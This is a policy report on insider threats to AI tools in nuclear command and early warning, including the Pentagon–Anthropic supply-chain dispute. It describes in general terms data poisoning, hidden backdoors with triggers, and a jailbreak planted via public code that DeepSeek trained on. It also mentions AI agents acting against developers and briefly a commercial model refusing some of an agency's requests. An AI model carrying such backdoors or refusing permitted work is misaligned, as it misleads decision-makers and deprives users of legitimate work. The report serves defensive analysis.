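# Insider threats to AI systems used in nuclear command, control and early warning

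## What nuclear command and early warning do, and where AI is used in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, support its leaders while they decide what to do, and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that uses satellites and radars to detect and assess possible missile attacks. The United States has automated parts of this work since the 1950s. Software that learns its behaviour from data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is newer. It requires additional people to gather the data, train the models and keep them running, many of them at private companies. Any of them could use their legitimate access to sabotage such a system or let someone else do so, which security officials call an insider threat.

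Far more is public about the American system than about any other. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes more than 250 components that accumulated over decades without any single design. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with those forces. He said he could not really say why, because engineers had built the system fifty years earlier along several different paths. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the exchange.

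### From a detected launch to an order

Infrared satellites run by the US Space Force detect the heat from an intercontinental missile's engines, usually within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines cut out, the missile coasts, and ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track it.

Both streams flow into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which merges them so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places the centre of this work at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado. Operators there follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which the 2026 edition defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or misleading sunlight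 that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. The rule matters because warning systems have raised false alarms before.

Accounts differ slightly on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026; not the Hayes quoted above), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president. The rule probably governs what commanders may assert with confidence but does not prevent every early phone call.

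An alert goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, whose staff convene a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and STRATCOM's commander to review the sensor data and the options. The president alone decides, and the chairman advises. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. A military aide who is always near the president carries a case with prepared war plans, and the president can choose one of them or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for another. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine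 near the coast perhaps half that, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

To order a strike, the president proves identity with codes printed on a personal card. Staff at the Pentagon and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers decode the message and check that it is authentic. Some weapons have electronic locks that prevent arming, which the crews must also release. Two people must confirm and act at the critical steps, and no one person knows enough to complete them alone.

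A requirement known in the field as "always/never" shapes all of this. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Hays uses the older terms, positive and negative control respectively. The two conflict, because each extra check against an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one. Tampering with a warning aid can endanger "never" by making it report missiles that do not exist, or "always" by making it miss real ones.

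The published numbers cover only whether a valid launch order would be carried out. A 2020 STRATCOM instruction, which Hayes obtained under freedom of information law, requires the military services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and complete every step in time. Hayes objects that the official calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes a valid, properly issued order, so it does not assess whether the order should have been issued. Other programmes, many of them classified, deal with unauthorised use, so this gap in one set of statistics does not prove that nobody checks.

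Where a piece of software sits along this path matters. Early warning systems are used to determine whether something is coming and what it is. Decision support tools combine those facts with intelligence and the state of one's own forces into a picture leaders can act on, and lay out their options. The launch chain begins only after the president has decided, and it must transmit the order faithfully. All three stages use automation. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that characterise threats from raw sensor feeds, software that presents options and their consequences under time pressure, and programs that compose the launch message once a human has made the decision. None of these makes the decision, but the first two influence what the decision-maker believes.

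### What a model is, and why nobody can simply read it

Missile warning relies on rule-based programs, which follow written instructions to identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can find the rule in the code. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems for these reasons.

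Machine learning arrives at its rule by another route. Take a toy model that must label infrared detections as "launch" or "not launch" from three measurements. It computes

score = w₁ × brightness + w₂ × duration + w₃ × speed

and labels the detection a launch if the score passes a threshold. The numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the model's weights. Nobody picks them by hand. Developers start with arbitrary values and run thousands of labelled past detections, the training data, through the formula. After each batch they compare the answers with the labels and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds the formula sorts the examples well. The weights, together with the layout of the calculation, are the model.

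A model with three weights is easy to interpret because a large w₁, for example, means that brightness counts for a lot. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, stacks many layers of such sums, each feeding the next. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and a single weight means almost nothing by itself. Someone inspecting ordinary code can look for the line that suppresses an alarm under some unusual condition, but in a trained model any such behaviour would be spread across many weights. Researchers can work out what some internal parts of a network respond to, but no method yet lists everything a large model will do. Testers therefore learn about a model mostly by giving it inputs and observing the outputs, and they cannot try every input.

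Few organisations train a large model from scratch. They usually fine-tune one that a company has already trained, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as intelligence reports or radar tracks. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers stored in a file. A checksum, a short digital fingerprint of a file, will show that the file has changed but not what the change does. Everyone who shaped the data at either stage, including people the military has never met, also influences the finished model.

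### Who counts as an insider

In October 2011 a presidential order set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, led jointly by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to help US agencies that handle classified information guard against threats from their own people. The task force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including its personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. The insider threat is the risk that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

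That last phrase is especially important for AI, because the definition covers both a saboteur who corrupts training data and an engineer who unknowingly loads a dataset that someone else has corrupted. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides unwitting cases into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accident. CISA also defines insiders more broadly, including contractors, vendors, the people who develop an organisation's products, and people who used to have access. On that reading, a programmer at an AI company can be an insider to a warning system without ever having entered a military building.

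### AI in the American system in 2026

The confirmed uses of AI near the core of NC3 are fairly modest. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still describes existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated. The clearest published example of machine learning close to the warning mission is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian organisation that warns of air and missile attack. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems. Their source dates from 2021, so the tool may have changed considerably since. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered data. STRATCOM is exploring how AI can support human decision-making, but Hays finds that the United States has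 made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Plans for AI go further than its current use, though none of those described here amounts to a fielded system. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human kept in the loop. He asked for data scientists who could help bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's main review of nuclear policy seven years earlier did not mention AI. According to Hays, the design of the next generation of hardened communications satellites leaves room for AI.

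Beyond that, one has to infer from indirect signs, as Saltini and colleagues acknowledge. They judge it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way, and they expect it mostly in strategic warning and decision support. They also expect it in a naval data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI, based on the link's specifications and official statements about priorities. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That seems weak support, because cleared researchers can test a model on research problems, or assess what it knows about nuclear weapons, without connecting it to a warning system.

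Those partnerships do show commercial models entering classified work. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to let cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia use its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the Department of Energy since April 2024 on a classified evaluation of its Claude models. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, commercial models are spreading much more widely. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, a secure platform with about three million military and civilian users, though a secure platform is not necessarily a classified one.

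An incident that spring suggests what can go wrong at this outer edge. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces came close to boarding it. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the account to the Pentagon and quotes Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, who thought an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. The outlet is partisan and gives few details. If Lynch is right, the analyst was an unwitting insider in the Task Force's sense, someone with authorized access who used a tool not built for the job.

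Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's use of AI. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and it has used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. They name one nuclear exception, the cybersecurity of NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was more worried in September, writing in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already entering parts of the wider nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

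The two judgements can both be true. Scharre and Depp describe what the Pentagon prioritises, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, counts everything that could influence a leader's view in a crisis. Together they put the near-term exposure mostly in nuclear-adjacent AI, the tools that feed information into NC3 but do not carry launch orders. AI is also likely to move further into NC3 itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve early warning, and that the restriction should apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

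### Russia, China and other nuclear states

There is far less evidence about other countries. Russia, like the United States, runs a large and ageing system under a single decision-maker. It inherited Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Perimeter shows that Moscow has been willing to automate functions close to the launch chain, but it predates modern machine learning and is poor evidence about AI in Russian warning systems today.

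China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to work around, and Saltini and colleagues think this lets it adopt new technology faster. Most of what is publicly known comes from Chinese research papers. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, describes a review of more than a hundred of them. The researchers fear that American AI could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China is developing its own algorithms, including some that help missiles manoeuvre past defences. Yet in a study this year, researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned that hasty reliance on AI could amplify false data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions. Such papers are good evidence of what worries Chinese officers, but much weaker evidence of what they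 have installed.

Britain and France have joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear use, and China has made a similar but narrower statement. Israel's best-known military AI, Gospel, turns battlefield data into tactical recommendations for conventional war. Open sources on India and Pakistan describe the command structure but not any AI within it. Both countries have few command hubs and keep them close to the political centre, which Saltini and colleagues flag as a possible single point of failure. If either country adopts AI in these hubs, there would be fewer separate stations whose staff might notice a problem with a corrupted tool.

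## Listing the people who can alter the system

Protecting any of these tools against insiders starts with a list of everyone who could change its output. In *AI Integrity*, a study of hidden tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means that nobody has secretly modified the model, its training data or the computers that run it. Security officers already keep lists of people who may see secrets, but those lists are meant to protect confidentiality. Protecting integrity requires knowing who can change each file, whether or not they can read anything classified. A contractor who marks vehicles in commercial satellite photographs may never need a clearance, yet those marks could affect what a military model later recognises as a missile launcher.

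### Working backwards from the screen

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a model that searches reports and satellite images for unusual activity at foreign missile bases and ranks the findings for the agency's analysts. The model does not transmit orders, but the analysts brief officers who advise on nuclear alert levels.

Whoever draws up the list can start with the ranking on the analyst's screen and trace it back. The ranking depends on that day's images and reports, the model's weights, and the standing instructions that engineers wrote to precede every query. The weights depend on the examples the agency used for fine-tuning and on the general model it bought. That model depends on an enormous body of text and images that its vendor collected, partly from the open internet. For each item, the list should name the people who can change it and the people who can approve a change. It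 should also name anyone who can delete the record of a change, even if that person never touches the model.

The list needs dates as well as names, because a former employee's work can still affect a trained model. If someone mislabelled training images two years ago and then left, the agency can cancel their password, but the effect of those labels remains in the weights until somebody retrains the model. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper for the Nautilus Institute, cites a survey that found 42 definitions of an insider or insider threat, only four of which covered former employees.

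Governments do not publish such lists, so the table below is an inference about the imaginary tool, informed by Banerjee and Aarne's account of how people could tamper with each stage of training. The column on vetting is the least certain. Personnel reliability programmes, the continuing checks on people with nuclear duties, developed around those who handle weapons and dangerous materials, and even at weapons sites they cover only some of the staff. Schouten cites a 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. The programme had certified just over a fifth of the 5,000 service members on the base.

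| People | What they can change | Who would probably notice | Does nuclear vetting plausibly reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and intelligence collectors | The images, tracks and reports that the model reads | Analysts who compare them with another sensor or source | Probably for missile warning crews; doubtful for other collectors; no for commercial satellite firms |
| Data labellers | The "right answers" from which the model learns | A second labeller, if two people label the same item | Unlikely |
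| Data engineers | Which records enter the training data, and the filters that should remove corrupted ones | Colleagues who review the code or compare the data with an earlier copy | Unlikely |
| Vendor's researchers and training staff | The general model, its later training and its weights | Colleagues who can see the training records; the customer sees only the finished model | Unlikely, though some hold security clearances |
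| Vendor's executives | Priorities, terms of use, and exceptions to security rules | The board, or employees willing to object | Unlikely, though some hold security clearances |
| Subcontractors | Datasets and software components they sell to the vendor or integrator | The company that hired them, if it inspects deliveries | Very unlikely; the military may not know their names |
| Integrators, who connect the model to military systems | Standing instructions, alert thresholds and data connections | Acceptance testers, and users who remember how the tool behaved before | Doubtful, unless their work touches NC3 itself |
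| Cloud and network administrators | Stored weights and logs; they may be able to replace one model file with another | Anyone who compares the file's checksum with the approved one | Doubtful, though classified systems require clearances |
| People who install updates | Which version runs, and when | A second person at the installation, or a checksum comparison | Probably inside a nuclear command facility; doubtful elsewhere |
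| Operators | What goes into the tool, and which results they pass on | Others on the same watch, and supervisors | Probably for warning and command crews; doubtful for ordinary analysts |

Nuclear vetting is probably most thorough for warning crews and operators. It is least thorough for the labellers, engineers and vendor staff who shape the model before the military receives it, and the military also sees least of their work. Colleagues can notice an officer behaving oddly on watch, but the buyer of a commercial model receives a finished file and knows little about how it was developed.

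Operators are easy to leave off the list because they seem only to use the model. But some companies retrain models on user ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a group of users could shift a model's behaviour by rewarding the wrong answers. This would not work on a classified system whose model never learns from its users. Administrators might replace the standing instructions without changing the weights, and a checksum of the weights would not reveal this.

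Each additional vendor adds people to the list. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May 2026 to use models or services from eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems. Banerjee and Aarne see an advantage in having several vendors, because employees can use one company's model to check another's, so compromising one vendor would not be enough. The check would be weaker if both vendors had trained on the same public data or bought from the same supplier. Similarly, in missile warning, two radars can confirm each other but do not provide the independence that dual phenomenology requires.

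### How someone on the list becomes a threat

Most people on such a list will never do any harm. Those who do may be witting or unwitting insiders, as in the Task Force's definition, or coerced insiders, who act knowingly but under threat.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, in a 2008 report that Schouten quotes, lists coercion among the motives of malicious insiders, which groups coerced insiders with witting ones. It seems better to treat them separately, because someone under threat may be looking for a way out and might use a confidential channel to report the pressure, which a committed saboteur would not. Coercion also seems to be rare, at least in espionage. A US defence study that Schouten cites found it behind only a small percentage of cases between 1990 and 2007.

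The agency also distinguishes active insiders, who act themselves, from passive ones, who only supply information. The threat from passive insiders is easy to underestimate for AI. An engineer who describes a company's data filters to an outsider has not touched the training data, but Banerjee and Aarne expect the description to help the outsider get corrupted data past the filters. They suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, but acknowledge that this would slow the work and leave a few people with unusual power.

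Schouten thinks negligent insiders are probably more common than malicious ones at nuclear facilities and could do as much damage. The same is probably true for AI, since the people who assemble training data handle far more material than they can read.

For deliberate harm, Schouten reports four routes that Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli set out in a chapter on terrorist threats to nuclear facilities:

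- **Insertion:** a group places one of its existing members in the organisation.
- **Recruitment:** a group approaches someone who already works there.
- **Outreach:** an employee approaches the group.
- **Autonomous action:** an employee develops the motive alone and acts without the group's help.

Hegghammer and Dæhli wrote about terrorists, but a foreign intelligence service could also place an agent in a data company, approach an engineer who works there, or accept an engineer's offer to help. A background check at hiring works best against placed agents. Schouten cites the view that more people turn against their employer over time than join intending harm, and a check at hiring comes too early to detect that change. An AI company that vets employees only at hiring therefore covers only one of these routes, and probably one of the less common ones.

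### Insiders, states and terrorists

Banerjee and Aarne also judge who is most likely to tamper with an advanced model. They put foreign states first because states have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, although the risk of exposure restrains them. They rate insiders "moderately likely" to try. Criminal penalties deter many, but an insider who goes ahead already has access and knows where the monitoring is weak. They give terrorist groups the same rating but a lower chance of success, because small budgets mostly limit these groups to crudely corrupting public data. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from theft or ransom, but include AI agents that act against their own developers.

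These ratings are two researchers' judgements about commercial models in general and are not based on a count of attacks. The groups also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, because a state can recruit an insider. An outsider can plant corrupted text on the internet and hope that a vendor collects it, but the data for the later stages of training is mostly private. To corrupt that data, a state generally has to break into the company's network or find someone who already works there. An official protecting a nuclear-adjacent model should probably not treat insiders as a lesser worry than states, because the most precise attack open to a state may well involve an insider.

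Schouten cites Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's finding that insiders carried out all the known thefts of nuclear material, alone or with outsiders. This supports the same conclusion only weakly, because stealing uranium is very different from editing a dataset.

Within AI companies, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives and junior technical staff. Executives can override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the review that should catch them. Junior researchers and engineers have little authority, but they work directly with training data, software and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

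Banerjee and Aarne worry most about executives when a company's AI suddenly becomes far more capable, because a chief executive could then build a secret loyalty into it. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest match because its engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently on the road, which is roughly what a saboteur would want from a backdoor. For a nuclear-adjacent tool, a plot by a chief executive seems less likely than ordinary misuse of authority, such as waiving a security check because a delivery is late.

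The law may deter insiders less than one would hope. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use espionage law if a foreign government was involved and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act otherwise. As far as they know, no court has decided whether that act covers employees who corrupt a model through access their employer gave them.

### Suppliers who act from a distance

Two episodes from 2025 show how people far from a system can affect it. In the first, which Banerjee and Aarne describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get around the model's safety limits. Pliny needed no access to DeepSeek, because the company's own staff collected the text and so became unwitting insiders. The account comes from an article that Pliny co-wrote, so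 there is reason for some caution about how much of the effect came from the planted text.

Judge Rita Lin describes a milder episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and partner companies to fix this. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Still, engineers at a private company had unintentionally limited what government staff could do with the tool.

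Anthropic has less influence over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, once it is running. The commercial service includes safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An access list would therefore have to show Anthropic's staff as building both versions but controlling part of the daily operation of only the commercial one.

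### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That difference became central to a legal dispute in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its reported uses. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear warheads, was funding work that used Claude. The dispute concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, not nuclear forces.

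Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

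Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system in order to spy on it or degrade it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses "any person" instead of "an adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the two courts' different results to this difference in wording.

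Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. He also said that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. If that account is right, the Pentagon had reason to object, because a president with under ten minutes to respond to a warning could not wait for a supplier's permission.

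In reply, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor, and cannot see what users type. The delivered model does not change, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement to alter its behaviour. The cloud providers and the Pentagon would test that replacement before use, without Anthropic supervising. The two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical way to enforce. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

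The government largely dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers then told the court that the danger was a poisoned new version of the model and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

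Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her view, Congress had aimed the older law at covert sabotage, which does not describe a company that argues openly over contract terms. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The officials' own conduct counted against them, because Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, which implies that the company was essential, and Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here" on a contract.

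Lin also wrote that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update without detection, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic. Her point applies to any access list. She noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. One possible explanation is that the tests compared the model's answers to realistic prompts with baselines and human answers, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that tests of behaviour alone can find backdoors. This weakness in testing would have given the Pentagon a better argument than the one about shutting Claude off, but that argument would have applied equally to every other vendor on its classified systems.

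The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He relied on Anthropic's own statements that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it held that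 the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

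Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the tool will do.

The majority's approach is more useful for drawing up an access list. Anyone who can change the model belongs on the list, whatever their motives. A vendor belongs there even if it keeps no access after delivery, because it can build in a restriction or a backdoor beforehand. Being on the list is a reason to check someone's work, but excluding a company is a much larger step. If the power to shape a model were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude every AI vendor it uses, and it could not use the label to tell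 which of them were more likely to do harm. Lin's demand for specific evidence is the better test for exclusion.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appears to be pending. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's injunction continues to block the designation under the older law.

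## How an insider who alters AI differs from one who handles weapons or orders

Nuclear states designed their defences against insiders around people who work close to weapons or orders. A launch officer might try to fire without an order, a guard might open a gate to thieves, a technician might damage a warhead, and a commander might issue an order without authority. Schouten sums up the traditional approach as "guns, gates, and guards". An engineer who corrupts a model's training data (data poisoning) may work for a private company in another city and never see a weapon.

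This contrast is easily overstated. Some of what looks new about the engineer also applies to any programmer who sabotages ordinary software, and the engineer has weaknesses that a launch officer does not.

### What is different about altering a model

A launch officer has to act at the moment they want the effect, but someone who alters a model can act months earlier. They can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company discovering a backdoor in its coding model nine months after release, when nobody can tell sound code from corrupted code. Investigators would then have to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

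Sabotage that doesn't involve AI can also have delayed effects. A programmer can plant a logic bomb, dormant code that runs when some condition is met, and a technician can damage a part that fails a year later. The longer an insider who alters AI waits, the more likely it is that someone will find the change or replace the model, and a backdoor in a warning aid achieves nothing unless its trigger appears in the right crisis.

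A bigger difference is that AI models are copied. A rogue technician can damage the warheads they service, while one altered model file goes to every office that installs it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Marine Corps has made GenAI.mil its standard AI platform and that the Navy uses it for sensitive unclassified work. If a shared model had a hidden fault, analysts in different commands could reach the same wrong conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. But a shared model also has more users who might spot the fault, and engineers can remove it everywhere by replacing one file. Copying probably matters most for nuclear-adjacent tools with many users, and less for a warning system that runs at a handful of sites.

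The engineer also needs no access to weapons or codes, so guards and gates do not stop them. But the codes, the electronic locks and the two people at each critical step remain in place, so tampering with a warning or intelligence tool cannot launch a weapon. The saboteur has to rely on a legitimate leader making a mistake. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and several worried about "good decisions based on bad information". Some feared that such information could prompt a mistaken retaliation, and others that it could make a president doubt a real warning or the ability of US forces to respond.

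When an insider has altered the AI, the officers on duty are loyal and do their jobs properly, so continuing checks on their trustworthiness would find nothing. The problem is what they see on the screen. Governments have always tried to deceive each other's officers, but a tool that has worked well for months has earned trust that a foreign source has not. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, describes research showing that people often trust the output of a generally reliable model even when they know it sometimes fails. It cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

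*AI nuclear integration* reports an experiment in which 113 people made decisions in a simulated nuclear crisis. Those who had repeatedly had good experiences with an AI adviser launched pre-emptive strikes more than three times as often as those who had no adviser or had seen it fail at least once. Experiencing a simulated catastrophic failure of the adviser during training reduced the effect. A simulation cannot reproduce the weight of a real decision, and real officers have training and colleagues, so the threefold figure should not be applied to a real command post. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a well-made backdoor would give users the same good experiences until its trigger appeared.

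The two-person rule, which requires that no one carry out a critical action alone, does not help if both people are reading the same corrupted display. The rule could apply earlier, when someone changes the data or the model. But it works in a missile silo because the second officer understands the task and can see at once if the first does something wrong. A colleague who approves a batch of 50,000 labelled images can see that the batch arrived and that a sample of the labels looks right, but can tell little from this about what the model will learn from the rest.

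Tampering may also pass for ordinary error, because AI models make mistakes anyway and users get used to them. Suppose a tool normally misses 5% of the events it should flag, and tampering raises this to 6%. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the tool has become worse, and wants an 80% chance of catching the change, needs about 3,100 such events. There are no real examples of nuclear missile attacks, so testers have to use simulations and records of test launches.

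Banerjee and Aarne think that performance tests can fairly easily detect general damage to a model's abilities, and that a one-point rise in errors would seldom decide anything in a nuclear crisis. A narrow failure that barely changes the average is more worrying. If it happened once, staff might well record it as another AI mistake without investigating. A technician who damages equipment can also pass it off as an accident, but an investigator can examine the broken part.

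Intent may also be harder to prove when an insider alters AI. Schouten describes the case of Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist believed to have mailed anthrax in 2001, killing five people. Investigators never settled his motives, but the mailings were clearly deliberate. When a dataset is mislabelled, it may be unclear whether anyone did it on purpose.

How much evidence remains depends on what the person altered. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sued a former doctoral intern named Tian for allegedly sabotaging its model training. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, and it dismissed him in August. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the claim concerned code manipulation. A court can read altered code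 and ask what honest purpose it could have had. Wrong labels scattered through a dataset are harder to judge this way, because careless workers produce them too.

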